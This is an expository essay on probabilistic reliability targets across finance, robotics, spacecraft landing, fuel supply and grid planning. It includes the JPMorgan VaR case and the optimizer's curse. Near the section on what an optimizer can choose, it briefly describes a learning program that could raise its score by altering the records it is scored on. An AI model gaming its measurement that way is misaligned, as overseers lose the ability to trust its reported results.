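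Many wealth managers now advocate goals-based investing, which maximizes the probability of reaching goals such as buying a house or retiring. Das, Ostrov and colleagues point out in *Efficient Goal Probabilities* that a low-volatility portfolio can still be risky for clients, because it can leave them unlikely to reach their goals. For example, a young person with little money who keeps all their retirement savings in cash has a very stable account but little chance of a decent retirement. They also argue that most people can understand a trade-off between two probabilities, but almost nobody knows how to assign utilities to their goals.

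Their example shows a mild form of the switch. An investor with $100,000 who wants $125,000 in five years should hold a portfolio with 4.71% volatility, which succeeds 72% of the time. One who wants $150,000 in six years should hold a portfolio with 18.12% volatility, which succeeds 51% of the time. The lower-volatility portfolio would reach this harder goal only 29% of the time. But after six years, the higher-volatility portfolio has a 5% chance of leaving the investor with less than about $73,000, while the lower-volatility one has a 95% chance of leaving at least $116,000. This difference matters unless the investor has no use for an amount short of the goal, such as $116,000.

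The economist Paul Samuelson made a similar objection to judging bets by the probability of coming out ahead. In his *Risk and Uncertainty*, a colleague refuses a coin flip that wins $200 or loses $100, but offers to take 100 of them because he would almost certainly gain overall. Samuelson replied that the colleague was ignoring the size of the improbable loss, which could reach $10,000. He proved that someone who maximizes expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth they might reach during the series must also refuse the series.

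Penalizing the size of the shortfall spreads losses across states only if the penalty grows faster than the shortfall, for example with its square. *Hedging Goals* (Krabichler and Wunsch, 2021) shows that minimizing the expected shortfall leads to the same policy as maximizing the probability of success. A shortfall of 120 in one state counts the same as shortfalls of 12 in ten equally likely states, so the investor still concentrates the losses in the states where money is most expensive.

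With the squared penalty, the investor with 100 and a goal of 120 ends up with about 108 in a typical market and about 90 in a one-in-a-hundred bad one. The average shortfall rises from 7 to 13, but the chance of losing everything almost disappears. The investor never quite reaches 120, because the last bit of shortfall carries almost no penalty, so the squared penalty is a poor choice for someone who must repay a debt of exactly 120.

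Another fix is to give credit for partial success. Das and colleagues describe a couple who want a $40,000 car but would get some satisfaction from one costing $35,000 or $28,000. Liang and colleagues likewise give their investor credit at the deadline for the fraction of the goal reached.

An investor can also pursue several goals at once. Campbell and colleagues maximize a weighted sum of two probabilities: that a household can pay for an emergency at an unknown date, and that it can afford a goal such as college or retirement at a known date. The household may choose not to pay for college even when it has the money, if paying would leave too little for an emergency. Having less time still greatly raises the wealth it needs. In their calibration, a household saving for a high-income retirement scores about 0.85 out of 1 if it starts at age 25 with $100,000. If it starts at 50, it needs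 about $1.07 million for the same score.

As the number of goals and partial goals grows, the objective comes to resemble an ordinary utility function, and someone has to choose the weights. Goals-based investing was supposed to spare the client that task. Das and colleagues solve this by computing the best attainable combinations of probabilities for many sets of weights and letting the client pick a combination without seeing the weights behind it.

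## Reliability over many steps: risk budgets and robots that stop

Most of the examples so far have a single moment of success or failure, such as the end of a winter or an investor's final date. But a drone or planetary rover can crash at any point in its mission, so its designers have to turn a reliability target for the whole mission into limits that a controller can apply at each step.

### Splitting the allowance

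Suppose a mission has 1,000 steps and a failure allowance of 1 in 1,000. The simplest method gives every step an equal share, which is one in a million. This works because of the union bound, or Boole's inequality, which holds whether or not the failures are related:

P(at least one failure) ≤ P(failure at step 1) + … + P(failure at step 1,000)

If position errors are normal, each step now needs a safety margin of 4.75 standard deviations, compared with 3.09 for a one-step mission. If the errors follow a power law with index 2, the margin grows 32-fold.

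How much of this extra margin is wasted depends on how the failures overlap, as Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*. If no two failures can happen on the same mission, the bound is exact. If failures are independent, the true risk is 0.09995%, almost the full allowance. But if a mission fails either at every step or at none, the true risk is one in a million, a thousandth of the allowance.

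Ono and colleagues think most practical problems are closer to the first case, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle doesn't usually hit another. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, are more worried about long missions. They point out that per-step limits ignore the correlation between one step and the next. For example, a boat that has drifted too close to the rocks will probably still be too close a second later. They also point out that on a long mission the limits become so strict that they act like absolute prohibitions. Planning the boat's trip in steps of a tenth of a second instead of a full second would also cut the allowance per step by a factor of ten, although the trip would be no more dangerous.

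### Moving the allowance to where it saves most

An even split also ignores that avoiding risk hurts performance more at some steps than at others. Ono and colleagues give the example of a racing car. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight, so a good driver takes most of the risk at the corner.

Suppose a car has to pass one corner and one straight wall with a total risk allowance of 1%. Its position error is normal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and each metre of margin costs 10 at the corner and 1 on the straight. An even split requires 2.58 metres of margin in both places and costs 28.3. The cheapest split gives 0.93% to the corner and 0.07% to the straight, which changes the margins to 2.35 and 3.19 metres and lowers the cost to 26.7. The implied price of a crash is about 690 at the corner and 69 on the straight under the even split. It is about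 400 in both places under the cheapest split, so moving more of the allowance wouldn't lower the cost any further.

Ono and Williams (2008), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, proposed a way to shift the allowance automatically:

1. Divide the allowance evenly and find the cheapest plan with the resulting margins.
2. Calculate the risk that this plan actually runs at each step.
3. Where the plan stays well clear of its margin, reduce that step's allowance towards the risk it actually runs.
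4. Share the freed allowance equally among the steps where the plan is right up against its margin.
5. Find the cheapest plan again, and repeat until the cost stops falling.

No round can raise the cost, but the method can stop before it reaches the best split. It would make no progress with the car above, because the car uses its full allowance in both places and step 3 frees nothing. Ono and colleagues later avoided this by treating the allowances as ordinary decision variables. The resulting problem is convex if the vehicle's motion is linear, the noise is normal and the cost is convex.

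Obstacles make the problem non-convex again, because the vehicle has to choose which side to pass on. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011), in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*, handle this with a branch-and-bound search, which discards whole groups of routes that provably cannot beat the best one found so far.

Ono and colleagues tested the approach on a vehicle that had to get around a randomly placed obstacle in ten steps, with at most a 1% risk of failure. The table gives averages over 100 obstacle placements. Particle control is a sampling method, and it used 100 samples here.

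| Method | Probability of failure | Cost (control effort) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.022% | 0.726 | 0.4 seconds |
| Optimized split | 0.96% | 0.666 | 55 seconds |
| Particle control | 12.4% | 0.635 | 42 seconds |

Particle control used the least control effort, but only because its plans broke the constraint. The optimized split used nearly all of the allowed risk and needed 8% less control effort than the even split, but it failed about 44 times as often. Ono and colleagues count it as a clear improvement, which it is if 1% is the right target. However, it saved only 0.06 per trip, which is worthwhile only if a crash is less bad than spending about ten trips' worth of control effort. For most vehicles a crash is far worse than that, so the even split's extra caution was worth the added effort.

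In *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation*, Pilipovsky and Tsiotras (2020) apply iterative risk allocation to one spacecraft docking with another. They also optimize how strongly the controller corrects deviations. Their solutions tend to let the docking spacecraft's final position vary as much as the constraints permit.

### Choosing where to land on Mars

Space missions already use explicit probabilities of success. Before NASA's two rovers entered the Martian atmosphere in 2004, operators decided whether to correct their courses based on whether the probability of a safe landing was above 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014) report these thresholds in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* and simulate a future landing that a computer would plan by itself.

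The lander can correct its course three times during descent, and each correction has a random error. The map covers a real 2-by-2-kilometre area of Mars at one-metre resolution, with steep slopes and rocks marked as failures. The objective is to minimize the distance the rover must drive after landing to visit a set number of scientific targets.

The method uses the union bound to replace the probability of failure with the expected number of failures. It then adds a penalty for failure and adjusts that penalty until the plan meets the constraint, so it returns both the plan and the penalty implied by the constraint.

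| Failure allowance | Risk of the chosen plan | Expected drive | Price of a failed landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.8 m | 725 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.8 m | 801 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.5 m | 911 m |

Two extra nines of reliability add less than 8 metres of driving. Most of that comes from a single switch of the aim point from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles around it. The switch lowers the risk to well below the 0.1% allowed in the second row.

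The last column suggests that all three allowances are too loose. Under even the strictest one, losing the rover counts as no worse than driving 911 metres, which no mission team would accept.

In these tests, the union bound made plans only slightly more cautious than necessary. On a separate path-planning map, plans with allowed failure probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1% failed in 8.05%, 0.81% and 0.06% of simulated runs.

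### Renewing the allowance or spending it down

Many controllers replan at every step. In model predictive control, the controller plans some way ahead, carries out only the first step, observes the result and plans again. The designer must decide how much risk of failure to allow in each new plan.

One option is to renew the allowance every time. Suppose a mission has ten legs and each new plan may fail with probability 1%. A controller can use the full 1% on the next leg every time, and the mission then fails with probability

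1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

Another option is a running balance, which starts at 1% and falls by the risk taken on each leg. This keeps the total within 1%, but if the early legs are safe, most of the risk can be taken late in the mission. For example, if calm weather keeps the risk of the first nine of ten legs at 0.01% each, 0.91% is left for the last leg, about nine times its share under an even split. Unused allowance has no value after the mission, so the optimizer will use it if that saves any fuel. People who live near the end of the route might reasonably object to bearing so much of the risk.

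Neither rule is consistent over time, which would mean that a plan that is optimal at the start remains optimal when the controller reconsiders it later. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a dust storm halfway through a mission, and nothing can go wrong before then. Safety is expensive in a storm, so the best plan accepts a 9.1% risk of failure if there is a storm and 0.1% if there isn't:

0.1 × 9.1% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1%

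If the storm comes, a controller with a renewed 1% allowance has to reject this plan and look for one with a ninth of the risk, which may not exist. If the weather stays clear, the controller can take ten times the planned risk. A running balance has the same problem, because it is also 1% in both cases.

*Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues, 2010) shows that this inconsistency arises in general when each new problem keeps the original probability level. It restores consistency by letting decisions depend on the whole probability distribution of the system's state, which is usually impossible to compute. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) restores it with only the constraint level as an extra state variable. In the example, the controller would carry an allowance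 of 9.1% into a storm and 0.1% into clear weather.

Wang and Gros use a similar rule that is easier to apply. Each new plan must be at least γ times as safe as the old plan would be from the current position, where γ is at most 1. The controller can always meet this requirement by keeping the old plan, so bad luck never leaves it without an acceptable option. With γ = 1, the mission keeps its original probability of success. With smaller values, the losses multiply. In their example, the first plan is 98% safe and γ is 0.99 at each of ten updates, which guarantees only

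0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.6%

The controller succeeded in 99.88% of 100,000 simulated missions. It failed about a hundred times less often than the guarantee allowed, because it computed each plan with the cautious scenario approach.

A consistent rule may not be the fairest, because it holds the planner to a total chance constraint, which accepts a 9.1% risk for anyone caught in the storm. Renewing the risk budget resembles a conditional constraint, which protects those people when possible but can leave the planner worse off with a forecast than without one.

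Changing the measure of risk can also give consistency. *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints* (2015) builds on a theorem that every time-consistent risk measure is a chain of one-step measures. Such a chain can be extremely cautious. If each of ten steps uses the average of its worst 1% of outcomes, the result reflects only sequences in which all ten outcomes fall in that worst 1%, which together have a probability of 1 in 10²⁰.

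Recent work on predictive control has focused on guarantees for the repeated planning process. *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (2026) proves that if the planning problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step. It also proves that the system meets its constraints in operation and performs close to optimally on average. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) brings both risk allocation and the choice of how strongly to correct errors into the control loop.

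### Controllers that learn

In reinforcement learning, a program usually gets a penalty for each failure or a cap on its average cost, rather than a chance constraint. Ono and colleagues compared the penalty approach with theirs on the obstacle problem. When the penalty was small, the planner typically drove straight through the obstacle, because the savings from the shorter route outweighed the penalty. A fixed penalty also gave very different failure probabilities depending on where the obstacle was.

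They see this as a weakness, and it is one for an operator who must guarantee a particular reliability. But varying probabilities are not a mistake in themselves, because a planner with the right penalty for failure should be more reliable where reliability is easier to achieve.

A cap on average cost can enforce a chance constraint if the cost counts failures. If a program averages at most 1 failure per 10,000 episodes, then by the union bound, at most 1 episode in 10,000 contains a failure. This guarantee no longer holds when costs measure severity or accumulate over an episode, so the programs in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* could meet their budgets and still have episodes with very high costs.

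Learning also becomes slow when failures are rare. A program that fails at the permitted rate of 1 in 10,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a failure. A program that fails at ten times that rate still has a 37% chance. The program therefore gets almost no feedback on whether it is meeting the constraint, unless its designers add a model of how failures happen or make failures more common in simulation.

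### The freezing robot problem

A robot with a strict harm limit may find no acceptable way to move. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

Suppose a delivery robot is to pass midway between two people standing 3 metres apart, and must stay at least half a metre from each. The robot would get too close if either person drifted more than 1 metre towards its path. The error in its prediction of each person's sideways position is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that is 0.3 metres after one second and grows with the square root of time.

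With a 1% limit on violations, the robot can use the gap only if it gets there within 1.7 seconds, and a 0.01% limit shortens that to 0.7 seconds. To pass between two people ten seconds from now, it needs a gap of 5.9 metres under the 1% limit and 8.4 metres under the 0.01% limit. A busy station has few gaps that wide, so the robot stays where it is.

Better predictions would help in this example, but Trautman and Krause argue that the problem has little to do with the individual predictions or their uncertainty. In a dense crowd, the gaps can be too narrow for the robot even if it knows exactly where everyone would walk if it weren't there. People get through such crowds because others make room for them, and a robot that predicts each person's path separately doesn't account for this.

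Their remedy is to predict the movements of the robot and the people together. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015) calls the model "interacting Gaussian processes". It is a joint probability distribution over everyone's paths. Because it includes how the robot and people cooperate to avoid collisions, a path can be acceptable if people are likely to step aside. An extended version also allows for uncertainty about where each person is going.

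*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) tested whether such cooperation improves navigation. The team completed 488 runs with a robot among real people in a university dining hall at peak hours. In later tests on recorded pedestrian data, a faster version of the method was about as safe and efficient as the pedestrians.

The remedy makes the harm limit depend on a prediction about other people's behaviour. If the model overestimates how often people step aside, the robot's calculated risk will be within the limit, and the robot will still walk into someone who is looking at their phone.

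### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that freezes in a dining hall is only an inconvenience, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops on a motorway may cause a crash.

Suppose a car has broken down in a motorway lane but can still roll to the shoulder. While it stands in the lane, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being hit each second. Rolling to the shoulder takes five seconds and carries a total risk of 1 in 1,000, or about 1 in 5,000 per second. If the harm limit is 1 in 10,000 per second, the car is not allowed to move, but it can stay in the lane indefinitely. After 100 seconds, the total risk from waiting is about 1 in 1,000, the same as the risk from moving, and after ten minutes it is about 0.6%.

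The limit works even less well if it covers only collisions that the car causes by moving. Standing still then counts as zero risk, so the car can meet any reliability target, however strict, by staying in the lane. A limit of 1 in 500 on collisions of any kind, from the breakdown until help arrives, would allow the car to roll to the shoulder but not to wait ten minutes in the lane.

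## When changing the odds becomes cheaper than preparing for them

The driver of a broken-down car can put out a warning triangle, which lowers the chance of a collision during each second the car stays in its lane. Most of the planners in the earlier examples could not change the odds. The town builds an oil tank for the winters it expects, but the size of the tank doesn't affect how much oil people burn. Operations researchers use the term "decision-dependent uncertainty" when a decision changes the probabilities themselves.

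### The tank and the contract

Suppose the supplier who runs the town's tank can also pay 80 to bind customers to a contract. Households then agree in advance how much oil they will take. Demand still averages 100, but its standard deviation falls from 20 to 2. The reserve above the average, including the price of any contract, costs

without the contract: 20z

with the contract: 80 + 2z

At five nines (99.999%), z is 4.265, so the larger tank is still cheaper, at 85.3 against 88.5. At six nines, z is 4.753 and the contract wins, at 89.5 against 95.1. The costs are equal when

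20z = 80 + 2z, which gives z = 80/18 = 4.44

This corresponds to a failure allowance of about 4 in a million.

The supplier's total spending barely changes at the crossover, but its plan changes substantially. Just below the crossover, the supplier builds a tank of about 189 and binds no households, while just above it, the supplier builds a tank of about 109 and binds every household. A small change in the target can therefore abruptly change the kind of action the optimizer chooses, and someone watching only the budget would not notice.

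With normal demand, it is hard to predict where the jump will come because z grows so slowly as the allowance shrinks. A contract costing 60 instead of 80 would become the cheaper option at an allowance of about 1 in 2,300, but at a cost of 100 it would not do so until about 1 in 72 million.

With heavy tails, the crossover comes at a much lower reliability target, because the cost of the buffer grows much faster with each added nine of reliability. Suppose demand above 100 follows a power law with index 2, scaled so that 99% reliability needs the same reserve of 46.5 as before. The contract again shrinks every surge to a tenth of its size.

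| Required reliability | Normal: larger tank | Normal: contract | Power law: larger tank | Power law: contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46.5 | 84.7 | 46.5 | 84.7 |
| 99.9% | 61.8 | 86.2 | 147 | 94.7 |
| 99.99% | 74.4 | 87.4 | 465 | 127 |
| 99.999% | 85.3 | 88.5 | 1,471 | 227 |
| 99.9999% | 95.1 | 89.5 | 4,652 | 545 |

In both cases the contract is cheaper once the reserve needed without it exceeds 88.9. If demand is normal, a supplier starting at 99% reliability reaches that point only after cutting the failure allowance more than 2,000-fold. If demand follows the power law, a 3.7-fold cut is enough, to about 1 in 365. At 99.9999% reliability, the contract saves 6% of the reserve cost with normal demand and 88% with the power law.

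The jump remains when shortages are given a price instead of a cap on their probability. With normal demand, a supplier who minimizes total cost switches to the contract when a shortage costs about 470,000. At that price, the chance of a shortage drops from about 1 in 105,000 to about 1 in 1.2 million, because extra reliability is much cheaper under the contract. No price would lead this supplier to choose a probability between those two.

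If the intervention is cheap enough, it can be the better choice even without an extreme target. Suppose the supplier could forbid customers to exceed their usual amount, and enforcement cost 5. The ban would be cheaper for the supplier than the buffer at any target above about 61%, because the supplier's costs don't include the customers' loss. The intervention's price also stops mattering once the buffer reaches a size limit. In the town with room for a tank of only 180, the optimizer selects the contract at any target above about 99.997%.

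### Models in which decisions change the probabilities

Decisions can affect uncertainty in at least two ways, according to *The L-Shaped Method for Stochastic Programs with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025). They can determine when the planner learns something, as when a company must explore a site to find out what it holds, or they can change how probable the outcomes are, as the contract does.

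In the simplest models, the possible scenarios are fixed and the decision makes some of them more likely. Other models replace the probabilities with a set of outcomes that the plan must handle, and let the planner pay to shrink that set. *Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) calls this kind of reduction "proactive uncertainty control."

*A Two-Stage Stochastic Facility Location Problem with Endogenous Demand Learning* (2026) is close to the tank example because its planner pays to control the variance of demand, but the planner does this by learning about demand. If the town could buy a forecast that predicted each winter's demand to within a standard deviation of 2, and could choose the tank's size afterwards, the average reserve would be 2z, as it is under the contract. If the forecast cost 80, it would also have the same effect on the supplier's budget as the contract,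 without limiting how much fuel customers burn.

These problems are harder to solve than ordinary chance constraints. The decision changes the probability distribution, so samples drawn beforehand describe the old one. The expected cost is also usually nonconvex, because it multiplies probabilities by costs and both depend on the decision. *Network Flexibility Design Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2026) notes that existing solution methods cover only specific classes of these problems.

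*On the Relevance of Incorporating Decision Dependence in Distributional Ambiguity* (Rahimian and Mehrotra, 2026) is an applied study that measures what planners lose by ignoring their own influence on demand. In one problem, a shop sets its prices and stock. Raising a product's price lowers average demand for it, changes how much that demand varies, and can send customers to substitutes. In the other, a firm's choice of sites affects how many customers it attracts. In both problems, the planner minimizes expected cost under the worst distribution in a set, which either depends on the decision or is fixed.

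Letting the set move reduced the shop's disappointment, the gap between its predicted and incurred costs, by up to 65% on average. In fresh test scenarios, costs fell by up to 11% for the shop and up to 7% for the firm choosing sites. But the larger pricing problems took 2 to 25 times as long to solve, and the location problems took 2 to 12 times as long. These benchmark problems assumed a link between decisions and demand, so a real shop that had to guess the link would gain less if it guessed badly.

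Power lines offer a case where the link is physical. A line that carries more power is more likely to start a fire when something goes wrong. Piancó, Moreira and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Dependent Uncertainty-Aware Distribution System Planning Under Wildfire Risk*, limit a line's failure probability with a formula of this form:

failure probability ≤ γ + β × (1 − w) × power flow

Here γ covers failures unrelated to the load, β is the sensitivity to load in dangerous weather, and w is the share of the fire risk that protective work removes. The paper sets w to 0.6 for coating a line and to 1 for burying it.

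Suppose γ is 0.1% and a full load adds 0.4 percentage points to a bare line's probability of failure. At full load, a bare line then fails with probability 0.5%, a coated one with 0.26% and a buried one with 0.1%. If the operator needs 99.7% reliability, coating is enough. At 99.8%, the operator has to either bury the line or coat it and cut the load by at least 38%. Above 99.9%, none of these measures works, because the remaining failures don't come from the load. As with the contract, each tighter target changes what the operator does as well as how much it spends.

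### Planners who take the current odds as given

A chance constraint with decision-dependent uncertainty looks almost like the ordinary one:

minimize cost(x) subject to P_x(requirement met) ≥ 1 − ε

The subscript means that the probability distribution depends on the decision x. A planner who solves this problem directly will weigh the contract against the tank, as the supplier did. Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, instead look for a decision that is the cheapest of those that would be safe under the distribution that the chosen decision produces. The distribution stays fixed when the planner compares this decision with the alternatives.

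Suppose the target is six nines, the contract is in force and the tank holds 109.5. A planner who takes the calm demand as given cancels the contract, since this saves 80 and apparently does no harm. Demand becomes erratic again, and the tank falls short in 32% of winters. The planner now takes a standard deviation of 20 as given and builds a tank of 195.1. With that tank, the contract appears to cost 80 and achieve nothing, so the planner never buys it back. The planner therefore stays with a plan that costs 195.1, although the contract and the smaller tank together would have cost 189.5.

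The idea comes from performative prediction, a branch of machine learning that studies predictions that change what they predict. The field began with a 2020 paper by Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then becomes congested. Another example is a bank that charges more to borrowers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default.

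A model is performatively stable if it is the best one for the data that appear after its release. It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that other model would produce. In symbols, with D(θ) for the distribution that follows the release of model θ:

stable: θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*))

optimal: θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ))

An optimal model never has a higher risk than a stable one, because its designers can also use the model's influence on the data to reduce risk. Repeated retraining usually finds a stable model quickly if the data respond smoothly enough to the model. Zhu and Han prove a similar result for chance constraints. If the planner repeatedly draws new samples under the current decision and solves again, the process converges when the decision affects the distribution only weakly and certain other conditions hold. Finding an optimal model is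 usually much harder, since it requires knowing how people would react to unreleased models.

A low estimated risk may also be bad for the people concerned. If a school withdraws help from every student it expects to fail, its predictions will look accurate partly because losing that help makes those students more likely to fail. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, however the predictions affect the outcome, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The potential harm depends on how much the predictor can influence people. *Performative Prediction* (2023) discusses a measure of this influence, "performative power", and suggests that it could inform antitrust investigations.

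So a planner who looks only for stable solutions will not restrict customers to make them predictable, but will not pay for insulation or a warning triangle either, since both help only by changing the probabilities.

### Three ways to raise a computed probability

The tank formula accounts for only two features of the contract, its cost of 80 and its reduction of the standard deviation from 20 to 2. Very different actions fit that description. The supplier could insulate the houses so that a cold winter requires little more oil than a mild one, bind the customers by contract, or just change the 20 to a 2 in the spreadsheet. In each case, a tank of 109.5 has a computed reliability of 99.9999%.

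| Act | Variation in the oil people need | Variation in the oil they may buy | Variation in the spreadsheet | Winters in which people need more than 109.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulate the houses | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 in a million |
| Bind the customers | 20 | 2 | 2 | 32% |
| Edit the spreadsheet | 20 | 20 | 2 | 32% |

Insulation reduces the hazard itself. The contract keeps the tank from running dry, but in about a third of winters people would still need more oil than it holds. Households would then go short instead, which the constraint doesn't count. The edit changes only the number, so the tank still runs dry in a third of winters.

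Restricting people can still be the right choice. Power lines helped cause the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and Californian utilities now switch off lines in dangerous weather so that they can't start fires. But Salimi and Nazaripouya (2026), in *Enhancing Operational Grid Resilience Against Wildfires Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainties*, point out that a shutoff sends power over other lines, which raises the risk of ignition there. It can also drive people to shelters outside the affected area, where keeping the power on becomes more urgent.

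Their model includes these effects, and its objective uses a weight α between 0 and 1 to balance serving customers cheaply against avoiding fires. If α were 1, only fires would count, and the safest plan would be to switch off the entire grid. Giving some weight to service keeps the optimizer from doing that. A chance constraint on fires would not prevent it if the objective ignored customers.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

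JPMorgan Chase is a well-documented case of changing the measurement. In January 2012 the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held a large and growing portfolio of credit derivatives. The portfolio pushed the whole bank over its one-day value at risk (VaR) limit of $125 million at the 5% level. Unless the computed risk fell on its own, the office had to sell positions or get the limit raised.

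According to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013), the bank then raised the limit temporarily, and at the end of January it adopted a new VaR model that the office had developed itself. The new model lowered the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. In the first quarter of 2012 the portfolio tripled in net size, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

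In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank's task force found that a spreadsheet used in the new model had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility.

The office's staff may well have believed that the old model overstated the risk. Banks do improve their models, and a better model can give a lower number. This change was dangerous because the people under the limit had built the new model, and the bank hurried to adopt it while they were over the limit. Selling positions would also have satisfied the constraint, but that would have been expensive, and changing the model cost very little.

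### What the optimizer is able to choose

An optimizer chooses only from the decisions its designer listed. If the list contains only tank sizes, the supplier's optimizer will choose a tank of 195.1 for six nines and one of about 220 for nine nines. It will never choose the contract, however expensive the tank becomes or however cheap the contract is, because the contract isn't on the list. Tightening the target makes the optimizer spend more on tanks, and if no listed tank is large enough, it reports that no solution exists.

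Leaving a decision's effect out of the model has almost the same result as leaving out the decision. If the contract is an option but the model treats the distribution of demand as fixed, the contract only adds expense, and the optimizer rejects it for the same reason the planner cancelled it.

Nearly all models in operations research leave out the option of editing the spreadsheet. The probability in a chance constraint is part of the problem statement, and no value of the decision variable x changes how the program computes it. At JPMorgan, people could change the calculation as well as the portfolio, so the formal problem described only some of the traders' options.

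Leaving actions out of the model removes good options along with bad ones. A designer who wants insulation without bans has to include insulation in the model and leave bans out, or else penalize customers' losses in the objective. This requires knowing in advance what the options are and whom they affect.

The protection also depends on the optimizer working from a model. A program that learns by trial and error from recorded results is limited only by the outputs it can produce. If one of those outputs changes the demand figures in the supplier's records, and the program's score comes from those records, the program can learn to produce that output even though nobody described it as a decision.

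## When the model is less reliable than the target

A computed failure probability can be wrong even if nobody tampers with the spreadsheet. The town's tank of 195.1 has a one-in-a-million chance of running short if winter demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20, the tank doesn't leak, and the arithmetic is correct. The chance that at least one of these assumptions is false is almost certainly higher than one in a million.

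### The floor set by model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the town's model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and a tank built from a wrong model runs short 10% of the time. The second term is then 1 in 10,000. The total can't be lower than that, even if the calculation gives one in a billion or zero.

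The chance of error may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

One of their cases is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in the United States. Some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. A 1999 analysis, which formed a key part of the safety report, put the probability below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis needed about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would leave a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did in fact treat the Earth's survival so far as stronger evidence of safety than it is, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark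 and Nick Bostrom noticed this flaw in 2005, five years after the collider started running.

Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw had not hidden any danger. As this case shows, a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion. The weak point of the floor argument is that nobody knows how likely a disaster is if the safety argument fails. One might also object that an error could just as well mean the risk is lower than calculated. Ord and colleagues reply that when the calculated risk is already close to zero, practically any other value is higher.

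The floor drops if a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that both are. But as with the backup pumps, a shared cause, such as an error in a theory that both arguments rely on, can undo most of this gain.

Extra capacity can also lower the floor on overall risk if it helps when the model is wrong. Suppose that when the model is wrong, the standard deviation of demand is 40 instead of 20. Raising the target from six nines to nine nines increases the tank from 195.1 to 220 and cuts the computed risk a thousandfold, but the overall risk falls only about sevenfold, from 1 in 103,000 to 1 in 740,000. If the model instead leaves out the chance that the tank bursts, the larger tank doesn't help. A distributionally robust constraint has the same limitation, because it protects only against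 the distributions that the planner included.

### Choosing the design with the lowest estimate

An optimizer tends to pick designs whose estimates are too favorable, so errors matter more than they would if it chose at random. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that someone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three options are equally good and each estimate has an independent normal error. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The effect is weaker when one option really is much better than the others.

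Estimates of very small probabilities are often wrong by a large factor, so the effect on them can be very large. Suppose a designer wants a failure probability of one in a million, but every available design actually fails once in 10,000 uses. Each estimate is typically off by a factor of ten in either direction (its base-10 logarithm has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1).

| Designs compared | Chance that at least one appears to meet the target | Median of the lowest estimate |
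|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 21% | 1 in 315,000 |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 1 in 16 million |

A designer who compares 100 designs will usually find one that seems nearly three times safer than the target requires but is actually a hundred times more dangerous than the target allows, and an optimizer may compare millions of designs. This selection effect also contributed to the failures of Deo and Murthy's sample-based plans, which the optimizer had fitted to the gaps in a set of 1,000 samples.

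Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, which pulls each estimate towards what is typical for options of that kind. Suppose engineers know from experience that the risks of such designs usually lie within a factor of about three of 1 in 10,000, while the estimates have the same tenfold errors as before. The correction then changes an estimate of one in a million to about 1 in 25,000, and an estimate of one in a billion to about 1 in 100,000. It removes most of the apparent extra safety because such low estimates are much more likely to come from a large error than from an exceptionally safe design.

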